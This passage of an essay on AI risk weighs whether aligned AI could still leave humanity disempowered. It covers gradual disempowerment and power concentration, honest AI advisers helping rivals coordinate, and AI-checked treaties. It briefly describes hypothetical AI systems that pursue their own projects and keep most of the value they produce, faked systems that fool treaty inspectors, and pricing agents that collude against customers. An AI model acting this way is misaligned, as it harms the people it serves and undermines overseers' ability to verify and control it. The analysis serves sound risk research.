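Davidson's point holds here, since delegating is better than refusing even if the owner can't take back control later. But the option to take it back adds only about 158 to expected earnings. If keeping that option would slow the AI-run company by more than about 1.6%, an owner who cares only about expected earnings does better to give it up. An honest adviser would have to tell the owner this, and the owner would knowingly accept a 2% chance of losing the whole business.

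Losing one company wouldn't be a catastrophe, but there could be one if most essential companies and public services made the same choice and relied on copies of one model, because a single flaw might then make them all fail together. Individual owners don't account for that risk, just as factory owners had no reason to count the damage to everyone else's air. A government could require essential industries to keep a tested alternative, much as hospitals keep backup generators. So a catastrophe would also require governments to neglect the problem or to have given up their own ability to take back control.

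Under the working version, owners could permanently lose control to systems that obey them, but only if they gave up the power to take decisions back, either knowingly or because neither they nor their systems noticed they were losing it. The unnoticed loss seems more likely, since few people would knowingly accept permanent disempowerment, while judgement can fade without anyone deciding that it should. For this to happen to nearly everyone, many people and systems would have to miss the same thing for years. That makes it a weaker case than a war that starts from fear of a first strike, which doesn't require anyone to make a mistake.

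## Could governments and economies stop serving people they no longer need?

Owners and directors can at least give orders to the AI systems that work for them. Most people don't own a company or run a ministry, so they deal with powerful institutions as workers, customers, taxpayers and voters. Part of their influence comes from the institutions being unable to run without them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens to that influence when AI can do people's work better and more cheaply. They think humanity could lose control of its civilisation this way, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

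### Why it matters to be needed

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. They also produce wars and pollution, but over time people have become richer, more numerous and longer-lived.
2. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy. It is also because institutions depend on human labour and thought, so a society that ruins its people ruins itself.
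3. As AI takes over the labour and the thinking, institutions depend less on people, and votes and purchases lose some of their force too.
4. Competition rewards institutions that act on this. Those that keep people involved lose ground to those that don't.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier.
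6. People could therefore lose their influence for good. Because human lives take a lot of land and energy, they could even die out.

Governments tax wages, recruit soldiers and police from the population, and rely on officials to carry out the law. This dependence gives people power over the state, because workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay carrying out orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to a rentier state, whose government gets its revenue from oil or another natural resource and has less reason to listen to its citizens. Automated police would remove another check on the government. Laws written by AI systems might too, if nobody could understand them without AI.

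Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on work. If half the workforce strikes, the government loses 40% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If taxes on work bring in only 5%, the same strike costs it 2.5%.

Culture has faced a similar constraint, because a society whose customs stopped people from working, fighting or raising children tended to lose out to its neighbours. Once AI does the work and the fighting, an ideology that is terrible for people could spread without weakening the society that adopts it. Tom Davidson, who rejects much of the paper's argument, agrees with this point.

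This may not look like a loss at first. 80,000 Hours' problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which politicians use AI advisers to win elections, which leads their opponents to do the same. Later in the scenario, officials find that they don't understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them.

In an 80,000 Hours interview published in January 2026, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. He thinks democracy spread because countries that educated and freed their citizens had stronger economies and armies, and that moral progress had little to do with it.

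Retired people are one counterexample. They do little paid work, yet rich countries spend a great deal on them because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Norway is another, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But pensioners live among workers who want pensions too, and Norway still depends on its citizens' work. No country has yet tried to sustain a democracy when hardly anyone's work matters.

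### Who would still own things, buy things and hold office?

Davidson answers the paper one domain at a time, beginning with the economy. People would stop earning wages, but those who owned the machines would receive the income from them, and their AI systems could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because making more of them is quick. Governments could also tax whatever was left.

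This protects people roughly in proportion to what they already own. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and returns on capital make up 40%. The poorer half of the population earns a quarter of the wages and owns 2% of the capital, so it receives 15.8% of all income. Then AI makes the economy ten times larger and wages disappear. The poorer half now receives only 2% of all income, about an eighth of its previous share, but because the economy has grown, its income is about a quarter higher than before. That is an average across the poorer half, and anyone who owns no capital would have no income unless the government or somebody else provided it.

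Davidson accepts that economic power would become much more concentrated. He only denies that everyone would lose it.

Kulveit replied that ownership is worth only as much as the state's willingness to enforce it, so people would depend on the state more heavily than they do now. Davidson objected that property already depends completely on the state. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered more convincingly that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. The state may be no more likely to fail people than it is today, but they would have no other way to support themselves if it did.

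The same co-author noted that most Americans and Canadians at the time had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so missed some of the biggest chances to gain wealth. Such rules exclude AI systems at least as firmly as ordinary people. They mostly favour the humans who are allowed to invest early, which again suggests that wealth would become concentrated.

On culture, Davidson argues that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money will still decide what to pay for. He expects people harmed by addictive content to do visibly badly, and others to copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit thinks this has the causation backwards, because culture shapes what people want. His example is a set of anonymous social media accounts that influence American political debate. The people who run them, in India and Pakistan, have very little money,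 yet they reach people more than ten million times richer than they are.

A commenter on the exchange drew some hope from the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostility to it because, in the commenter's view, hardly anyone who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. AI would end that scarcity of wit. If people who defend human interests paid for only 1% of AI-made content, that share might still be about as engaging as the other 99%, and audiences could choose the message they preferred. That helps only if audiences prefer what is good for them. The working version doesn't guarantee this either, because it makes a media company's AI honest with the company, and viewers aren't the AI's principals.

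Davidson agrees that ordinary citizens could lose their say in government once the state doesn't need their work. But he can't see how the people at the top would lose theirs, since presidents and the heads of AI companies would have loyal AI systems to carry out their orders and warn them of trouble. Without misalignment, the likely result is therefore power concentration, with a small number of owners, executives and officials still in charge.

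Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even if alignment is solved. He guesses they are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment, but this is a rough estimate from notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper.

### Whose orders does a government's AI follow?

Kulveit's main reply is that AI systems in institutions will serve those institutions, and the people who nominally run the institutions may have little control. He points to Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs in the thirteenth century. The king once had a lot of control over these taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer has any real say over them.

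Kulveit thinks an American government with powerful AI would face a similar choice. If its systems serve the government as a whole, officials will end up approving decisions they don't really make. If they serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and the rest of the state and the citizens would fight it.

One commenter thought the history of kings was evidence against leaders gradually losing power to AI, because British kings lost theirs through rebellion or the fear of it. Charles I was executed after trying to overrule Parliament, and James II lost his throne after trying the same. Later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to others, including Louis XVI. On this reading, loyal AI systems wouldn't rebel and take power from presidents as Parliament did from kings.

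Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the problem coming and change the systems' goals. He also asked why a system that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

The answer depends on what it means to serve an institution. The working version allows an organisation to be a principal, so Kulveit's scenario isn't automatically misalignment. But a ministry doesn't have wishes as a person does. Its AI could follow the minister's orders, which would leave at least one human with real power. It could follow the law that set up the ministry, and few such laws tell a ministry to neglect the public. Or it could pursue whatever has made the ministry grow in the past, such as a larger budget. That would leave everyone out, but it is hard to say who wanted it. This last case resembles a company killing its shareholders to raise its share price, which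 the working version excludes.

Several obstacles acting together are more realistic than any one alone. Suppose a new minister tells the ministry's AI to raise payments to people without work. It replies, truthfully, that the budget law forbids this, and that changing the law would leave less money for defence while a rival is arming. The minister can't check the second claim and drops the idea, as does the next minister. The payments never rise, though nobody has disobeyed an order or lied. But a legislature can still change the budget law. People would lose control permanently only if those with the authority to change the rules kept finding reasons not to, even when their own interests were at stake.

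Much of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it to mean, roughly, that a system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He concedes that the argument fails if "aligned" means carrying out what all of humanity would want on reflection. Davidson says that if systems handled such conflicts as well as a fairly competent human would, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. The working definition is closer to Kulveit's but also requires honesty, which makes it harder for the people at the top to lose control without noticing.

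Another co-author suggested that they might notice but not care enough. A leader could accept a bargain that keeps them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over with no limits on what it does. Others would feel pressure to accept similar bargains, since anyone who fell behind now would have no say later. Davidson thought this scenario still relied on misalignment, because the leader could instead leave everything to an AI that represented their interests. The co-author disagreed, arguing that people already sacrifice the long term for selfish reasons.

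A leader who understands the bargain isn't the victim of a disloyal system, so the first hundred years fit the assumption that every system serves its principal. After that, the AI no longer acts for anyone, and the assumption no longer holds. Nearly every powerful person would also have to accept such a bargain, although they would lose little or nothing by leaving a loyal system in charge.

### Davidson's attempt to make the argument work

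Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they pursue pointless projects of their own when they can get away with it. Firms that tolerate this get ahead, and people adopt ideologies that excuse it, such as the view that an AI's wish to make paperclips is as good as any other. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that keep more than 99% of the value for themselves. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree to stop this, but they distrust one another too much.

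In this version people probably survive, but nearly everything the economy produces is worthless to them. This outcome depends on AI systems that keep most of what they produce. If every system serves its principal, a firm doesn't need to tolerate systems that do this, and competition gives it no reason to.

Davidson then tried again, assuming alignment was solved. Most of this second attempt relies on companies that stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery, which the working version excludes. The remaining part is about people who care about the long-term future. They could keep their share of the world's wealth by investing their money, but that share might be below 1%. If humanity voted on how to use the resources of space, they would lose, even if every voter had honest advice. The result might be a terrible waste, but it wouldn't be a loss of human control, because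 a majority of humans would have chosen it. Davidson found these arguments more convincing than he had expected, but he still didn't consider the threat large.

### Power that nobody seized

If a few people are likely to keep control, it matters whether the residual-risk test should count that outcome. The philosopher Simon Friederich has argued that AI is dangerous precisely because it reliably does what its operators want, when it does. Whoever has a near-monopoly on such systems might be more powerful than any nuclear-armed state today. Laws could limit what leaders do with the systems, but the systems would still obey a leader who broke those laws. Friederich compares this to an army that puts its leader's intentions above the rules.

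Friederich expects that even if the first operators of obedient AI are benevolent, someone will eventually abuse it, because power corrupts people and new operators replace old ones. This danger lasts as long as obedient AI exists, whereas the danger from misaligned AI mostly ends once people learn to align it and do so. If an abuser had a 1% chance of gaining control each year, the chance of this happening at least once in three centuries would be about 95%. Friederich would prefer AI systems that no individual can take over, with some of the independence of a university or a constitutional court.

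Most of this argument is about abuse, so the test excludes it. *Against racing to AGI* cites Friederich for the risk that someone misuses aligned AI, and lists gradual takeover by aligned AI as a separate risk. Unplanned power concentration is neither, because nobody sets out to dominate and some humans stay in charge. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent behind it. In the path it describes, AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive. That could happen while the owners do very well.

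Under the working version of the question, harm that people foresee but don't intend isn't misuse. The question therefore still covers a firm that replaces its staff to make production cheaper, even if it knows they will lose all their bargaining power. It also covers a legislature that cuts benefits only because it wants the money for something else.

Repression is harder to classify. Duvenaud expects that if 30% or 40% of people have no work and plenty of time to campaign, states may collapse unless they restrict protest. Wiblin pointed out the tension in people losing their political power because they had become so good at using it, and Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant. A government that bans protest does aim to take power from its citizens, so under the exception for fear, it stays in the test only if it would lift the ban once the threat had passed.

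It is also unclear why a government in that position wouldn't pay people more, since keeping them comfortable would take a shrinking share of a growing economy. Duvenaud worries that people who live on a fixed amount of public money would compete for it, giving each group a reason to silence the others. He admits that they could instead campaign together for a larger amount.

Whether such an outcome is a catastrophe depends on whether it can be undone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count disempowerment as permanent only if there is no realistic way to restore people's influence, regardless of living standards. Their definition is about all of humanity, but if 1,000 people keep control of a world of 8 billion, almost everyone has still lost it, and it makes little difference to them that their rulers are human. It therefore seems reasonable to count permanent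 power concentration as a catastrophe.

Past oligarchies had weaknesses that gave other people a chance to regain power. Rulers died, quarreled with each other, and had to make concessions to the soldiers and taxpayers they relied on. Loyal AI could replace the soldiers and taxpayers, and Friederich speculates that it might help a dictator live much longer. Rulers would still quarrel, but a faction seeking allies would gain less from public support than factions did when armies needed human soldiers.

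### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss leads to further losses, but leave out the reactions that could slow or reverse them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. American film and television writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects larger conflicts, perhaps between people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people who have lost their jobs to AI. Expectations of powerful AI could provoke such a conflict before the technology arrives.

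This is a fair criticism of any account in which nobody fights back. But Jedlička's examples also show why timing matters. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, while the writers could pressure the studios because the studios still needed scripts. Kulveit's argument is about what happens after people have nothing left to withhold, so resistance is most likely to work before then. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. By then, machines might be doing the policing. Jedlička claims to show only that a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely, not that disempowerment is impossible.

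Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls its economy, and the United States has regulated AI lightly. They probably won't all treat people without work the same way. If even one large country kept its citizens in charge, the loss wouldn't be global. Competition might gradually weaken that country, though probably more because human decisions are slow than because people are expensive to support.

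Duvenaud draws a comparison with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. This is a good warning against assuming that owning today's assets guarantees a share of tomorrow's. But the new wealth went to other people, so if every AI system serves a human or a human organisation, the comparison suggests that some people will lose their position to others, which is again concentration.

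Duvenaud thinks the frightening period comes later, when the economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce again. A family living on an acre of land might then seem selfish, because the same resources could run millions of virtual minds that many people find more deserving. If there is no misalignment, the AI systems wouldn't demand that land for themselves, so humans would have to take it from other humans, by law or by force. Duvenaud says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small income forever.

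He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, but that includes doom caused by misaligned AI. In the future he considers most likely, gradual disempowerment progresses somewhat before alignment fails or a faster takeover happens. The estimate also depends on his values, and he says it would be only 5–10% if he thought a future full of competing, unfamiliar beings was a good one.

Under the working version, governments and economies could stop serving most people, but they would probably still serve some. For all humans to lose power, the people at the top would have to give up control of systems that still obeyed them, and Kulveit et al. give no convincing reason why they would all do so. Unplanned power concentration is much more plausible because it doesn't require a war, a serious error or anyone who wants to dominate.

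This outcome would require the people who keep power to go on neglecting everyone else even when helping them would cost very little. That is plausible, since rich countries have long tolerated extreme poverty abroad without wishing anyone harm. Such neglect would be less likely if people got secure property before their work lost its value. Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give everyone capital from the proceeds, and let them spend only the returns, so that their income wouldn't depend on a new political decision every year. Their income would still depend on the state respecting their property after it no longer needed them.

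## Would honest AI advisers let people coordinate their way out?

On most of the routes described so far, someone could turn back at some point. A board can refuse an irreversible step, and a legislature can give people property while their work still has value. People miss such chances because they don't see what is coming, or because they can't rely on others to turn back too. If everyone in power had a brilliant and honest AI adviser, the lack of foresight might largely disappear, and the advisers could perhaps help with the lack of trust.

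This is the most general reply to the claim that danger would remain without misalignment or misuse. It has five premises:

1. AI advisers foresee the disaster while people can still prevent it.
2. They warn someone who has the power to prevent it.
3. That person believes the warning and acts on it.
4. If nobody can prevent the disaster alone, the advisers help the parties find an agreement that all of them prefer.
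5. The parties can enforce the agreement, including against outsiders.

The working version guarantees only that a system tells its principal what it foresees. It does not specify how much the system foresees or what the principal then does.

### Disasters that one person can avoid alone

In the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' disempowerment paper, one critic argued that the problem wouldn't be existential if people had solved one-to-one alignment. People would ask their AI systems where a proposed way of running a company or government would lead, and they would choose something else if the answer was that all humans would lose power. This doesn't require cooperation, since a shareholder who wants to keep power has a selfish reason to vote against a plan that would take it away. The critic conceded that problems that do require coordination might be different.

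Another participant thought anyone who stopped to ask would lose to competitors. Once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, they argued, an organisation that waits days for humans to think will not survive. Suppose team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week, and team B asks for the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the participant expected it to be A, with no humans in power.

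The critic answered with a different model, in which two evenly matched AI companies, A and B, race each other and chance gives one of them a head start of up to three months. Only B cares whether its humans keep control. If B had to spend a month making its systems safe, it would win only if it had started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If alignment is solved, B avoids most of that delay, and its AI can compete as hard as A's while still letting the owners decide what to do with the proceeds, so B wins almost half the time. This is close to Davidson's view that owners can stop supervising the work and still own the money.

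One of the paper's authors doubted that leaders are free to act on such advice, because chief executives and prime ministers mostly serve the institutions they head. The author imagined an assistant telling someone that their country is on course for disempowerment and needs massive government reform, then saying it can't help because destabilising the government is illegal, and offering mental health advice.

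The joke is relevant to the second premise. The critic was confident only that some powerful people would take good advice and keep their power. A worker who is losing all bargaining power can get an equally honest warning and still have no way to act on it. Advisers therefore help least with unplanned power concentration, where the people who could stop it aren't the ones it harms.

### A few governments with a lot to lose

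Self-interest isn't enough when one party's restraint leaves the danger in place, as with the hundred polluting factories. Carl Shulman's version of the reply, from the discussion of Critch's stories, depends on only a few parties having to agree. Shulman put the output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. Together, these countries made up about 42% of the total. The world figure seems to be adjusted for local prices while the others aren't, so the countries' true share was probably larger. The AI industry is even more concentrated.

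These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Shulman expected them to force a slowdown if their own AI systems warned that conflict or unregulated AI havens would kill everyone, including their own leaders. These governments are few enough to bargain with one another, and rich enough to give up a lot and still stay ahead of smaller countries. Shulman compared their motive to the fear of nuclear war, which is much stronger than the motive to protect the climate for other people's benefit.

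That comparison fits some dangers better than others. A leader who starts a nuclear war may be dead within the hour, but waste heat builds up and aquifers drain over years, so a leader might expect to retire before the worst damage. Another participant thought the many nuclear near misses showed strong pressure away from the worst outcome, because every crisis stopped short of it. Luck may also explain this record, since nobody would be around to study it if a crisis had ended in all-out war.

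Shulman claimed only that reasonably good one-to-one alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk", and he made an exception for a world where AI lets tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone can stop them. Critch gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. Much of this disagreement is about how people behave when they are well informed, so better knowledge of AI systems wouldn't settle it.

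### Will the warning come, and will anyone believe it?

AI systems could be very good at most things and still poor at noticing slow social damage. A participant in the disempowerment discussion suggested that developers will build the abilities that sell, and noticing such damage may not be one of them. The participant also described the opposite view, that there is little point in worrying because humans can't foresee a problem that an equally capable AI misses. But people can prepare for dangers they can't predict in detail, for example by keeping a tested alternative to any system they depend on.

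A correct warning can also fail to persuade. One commenter compared a future AI adviser to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports haven't produced enough action. People may also suspect the motives of whoever gives the warning. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

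People would have similar doubts about AI advisers. The working version assumes the advisers are honest, but not that those they advise have proof of it. As one participant observed, it is irresponsible to trust even a perfectly aligned system without strong evidence that it is aligned, and such evidence may be very expensive. Those who trust their systems without that evidence will get ahead of those who wait for it.

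Even if everyone believes a warning, they may not act on it. Suppose a company's AI adviser says that the industry's race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company could reduce this to 9.5% by dropping out. The owners would have to give up a fortune to lower the risk by half a percentage point, and they might reasonably say that the other companies are the problem.

Some people may get worse advice than others. A government might keep its best system secret only because it fears theft. The legislature would then have to use a less capable adviser to check the government's plans. A weaker country might refuse a fair treaty because its own system couldn't rule out a hidden trap.

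### Bargaining when each side has its own adviser

An adviser that serves one side will try to get that side a good deal, which can put the whole agreement at risk. Suppose two states are dividing benefits worth 100 from a slower, safer AI industry, and each can make a moderate or a tough demand. The first number in each cell is State A's.

| | State B is moderate | State B is tough |
|---|---|---|
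| **State A is moderate** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **State A is tough** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

If both sides are tough, the talks fail and both get nothing. Each side does better by being tough with a moderate rival and moderate with a tough one. If neither can tell what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each is tough 40% of the time. Tough and moderate demands then both earn 42 on average, so neither adviser can recommend anything better. Both sides are tough 16% of the time, so the talks fail that often even though neither side received bad advice.

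Shulman's point about death makes a big difference here. If each side loses 1,000 when talks fail, instead of being left with nothing, each is tough only about 1.9% of the time, and fewer than one in 2,700 negotiations fails. But this assumes that failure makes catastrophe certain. If failed talks carry only a 1% chance of losing 1,000, each side is tough a third of the time and the talks fail 11% of the time. Honest advisers would often have to report uncertain risks like this one, because a breakdown in talks seldom guarantees catastrophe.

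### Could rival systems redesign themselves to cooperate?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, suggested in the discussion of Critch's stories that people could leave much of the coordination problem to AI. Each side with a loyal system could ask it to design a more cooperative successor. Kosoy added that a system has a reason to become cooperative if there is even a small chance that its peers will do the same.

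In the earlier arms race, each state got 3 if both kept human approval for their weapons and 2 if both automated. A state that automated alone got 4, and its rival got 1. Now suppose State A adopts a system with the rule "automate, unless the other side's system verifiably follows this rule". If State B doesn't adopt the rule, both automate and A gets 2, as before. If B does, both keep human approval and A gets 3. Adopting the rule never leaves A worse off in this example, so it is worth doing however unlikely B is to follow. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied agreements of this kind, between programs that can read each other's code, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

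Honest advisers can solve the problem this way only if each state can verify the other's AI system. A state could show its rival a fake system, getting 4 if the fake passes inspection and 2 if it doesn't. With these payoffs, cheating is worthwhile only if more than half of all fakes pass. But if automating alone would win the state lasting dominance worth 20, cheating is worthwhile once more than about one fake in eighteen passes. To deter it, inspectors would have to catch over 94% of fakes, and today they can't read a neural network's intentions from its code. A state could also show inspectors a genuine system and run a different one elsewhere.

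Kosoy thought the question needed much more research, and said only that it seemed plausible that solving one-to-one alignment would be enough.

### How AI could check and enforce a treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. It would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep using current, safe applications. The proposal relies heavily on verification, because the parties don't trust each other.

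AI could do some of this work by comparing satellite images, electricity records and chip sales to find undeclared data centres, and by reading far more computer logs than human inspectors could. It might also make inspections less intrusive. States resist inspection partly because inspectors learn their secrets. An AI inspector could examine a rival's models inside a sealed facility, report only whether they complied with the treaty, and then be erased.

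Both states would first have to trust the inspector. They would need to examine how its developers trained it, check the chips it runs on, and make sure a one-word report couldn't carry a hidden message. They would also need proof that the models it inspected were the ones in use. Because the inspector would serve two governments with opposing interests, one-to-one alignment wouldn't be enough. Kosoy noted that aligning one AI with several users takes additional research, since someone has to decide how to balance their goals.

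Detecting a treaty violation doesn't stop it. The parties could let an AI system switch off the chips of anyone who broke the treaty. This would be much safer than the automatic punishment in Flash War, because a false alarm would waste some computing time rather than kill everyone on Earth. But a state determined to break the treaty could remove the switch and put soldiers around its data centres. The other parties would then need to impose sanctions or use force, and they might hesitate.

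Enforcement would also have to be quick. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American AI companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six months to a year. If inspectors took a year to find a secret project, it might already have overtaken everyone who obeyed the treaty.

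### What groups of AI agents do in experiments

Researchers have tested AI agents in simple games, though not in anything close to a treaty negotiation. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had five language-model agents share a lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents chose how much to catch and then talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the lake's limit. The agents could each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each took 12, the stock would fall to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, too little for the third month's catch.

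Most of the models emptied the lake, and even the best avoided doing so in fewer than 54% of runs. Letting the agents communicate helped, as did prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone behaved as they did. The researchers attributed most failures to the models being unable to work out the long-term effects of their actions. This is encouraging for the argument that honest AI advisers could help people coordinate, since more capable systems should be better at predicting those effects.

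Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) is less encouraging. Each player started with 100 points and could keep them or put them all into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the players. In a group of four, a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so keeping the points is better for the individual but worse for the group. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while its o1 model, which reasons at length before answering, contributed 20% of the time.

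The two results are compatible. In the lake game, a player who thinks ahead can see that overfishing will soon hurt everyone, including themselves. In a single round of the points game, thinking ahead only shows that acting selfishly earns the player more points. But players in the points game had no way to make a binding agreement, so the result doesn't show that a more capable adviser would fail to propose one.

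Pricing programs have learned to cooperate without an agreement. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing firms. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. Two of them typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Collusion was weaker with more firms, and the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it. Fish and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that agents based on GPT-4 also reached high prices, within a few hundred rounds. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

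These programs enforced cooperation by punishing each other, which suggests that AI systems could sustain some agreements without a court. But they could see every price and had many chances to recover from a price war. States in a nuclear crisis may have only one chance, and they can't see each other's plans. The programs' cooperation also harmed customers, who weren't part of the arrangement.

Großmann cites two 2026 studies on ethics and conformity in groups of agents. They suggest that groups can fail in ways that single agents don't, but neither shows how well more capable agents would negotiate for rival principals. A better test would give each agent its own human principal and private information, let the agents draft binding agreements, and let the humans decide whether to sign them.

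### Slowing down alone

AI developers already show how some people respond to a danger when they can't rely on their rivals, although their warnings come mostly from humans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Amodei argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, described steps Anthropic had taken alone. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

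The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If Anthropic kept this up as AI progress accelerated, the group expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

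The critic's model of two competing companies suggests why the training delay was tolerable. A company that actually fell six weeks behind would see its chance of winning drop from 50% to 25%, but one that lost only three days would still have a chance of about 48%. A company acting alone can most easily adopt the measures that slow it down least.

Without misalignment, Anthropic would have had less reason to delay, so this isn't a direct test of the adviser argument. But it shows that a warning can be sincere, and that people can act on it, while the race continues at almost the same speed. Others in the industry had described the same problem. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

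### Slowing down together

The obvious remedy is for the companies to slow down together, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei's September essay asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies needn't wait for one. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

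The pricing experiments show why antitrust law restricts cooperation between rivals, which may come at their customers' expense. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. An exemption may not be necessary. One position up for debate in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is that existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. While that remains debated, AI advisers that designed an excellent agreement between companies might still have to warn them that signing it could get them taken to court.

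Governments can avoid this problem by imposing the same limit on every company. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could already do so with very little preparation. In September, the White House instead reached an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

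A national limit wouldn't bind other countries. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly for this reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

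The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. The compact could involve many of the governments in Shulman's argument, which no company could do alone. But none of the guardrails limits how fast AI advances, and the announcement doesn't explain how anyone would enforce them.

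Honest AI advice may also come too late, because advisers good enough to design and verify a treaty may not exist until the race is nearly over. Shulman expected such systems to do most of the technical work on cooperation, but thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the humans developing them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi argues that companies and governments must prepare to cooperate before they need to, or they will have to use much worse methods.

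## What does each answer imply for how AI risks are classified?

Under the residual-risk test, structure is a risk source if some risk remains without misalignment and misuse, and otherwise it can only be a risk factor. The distinction matters for governments that slow an AI race, because they may be preventing a catastrophe that competition would cause by itself, or only giving developers more time to fix misaligned systems.

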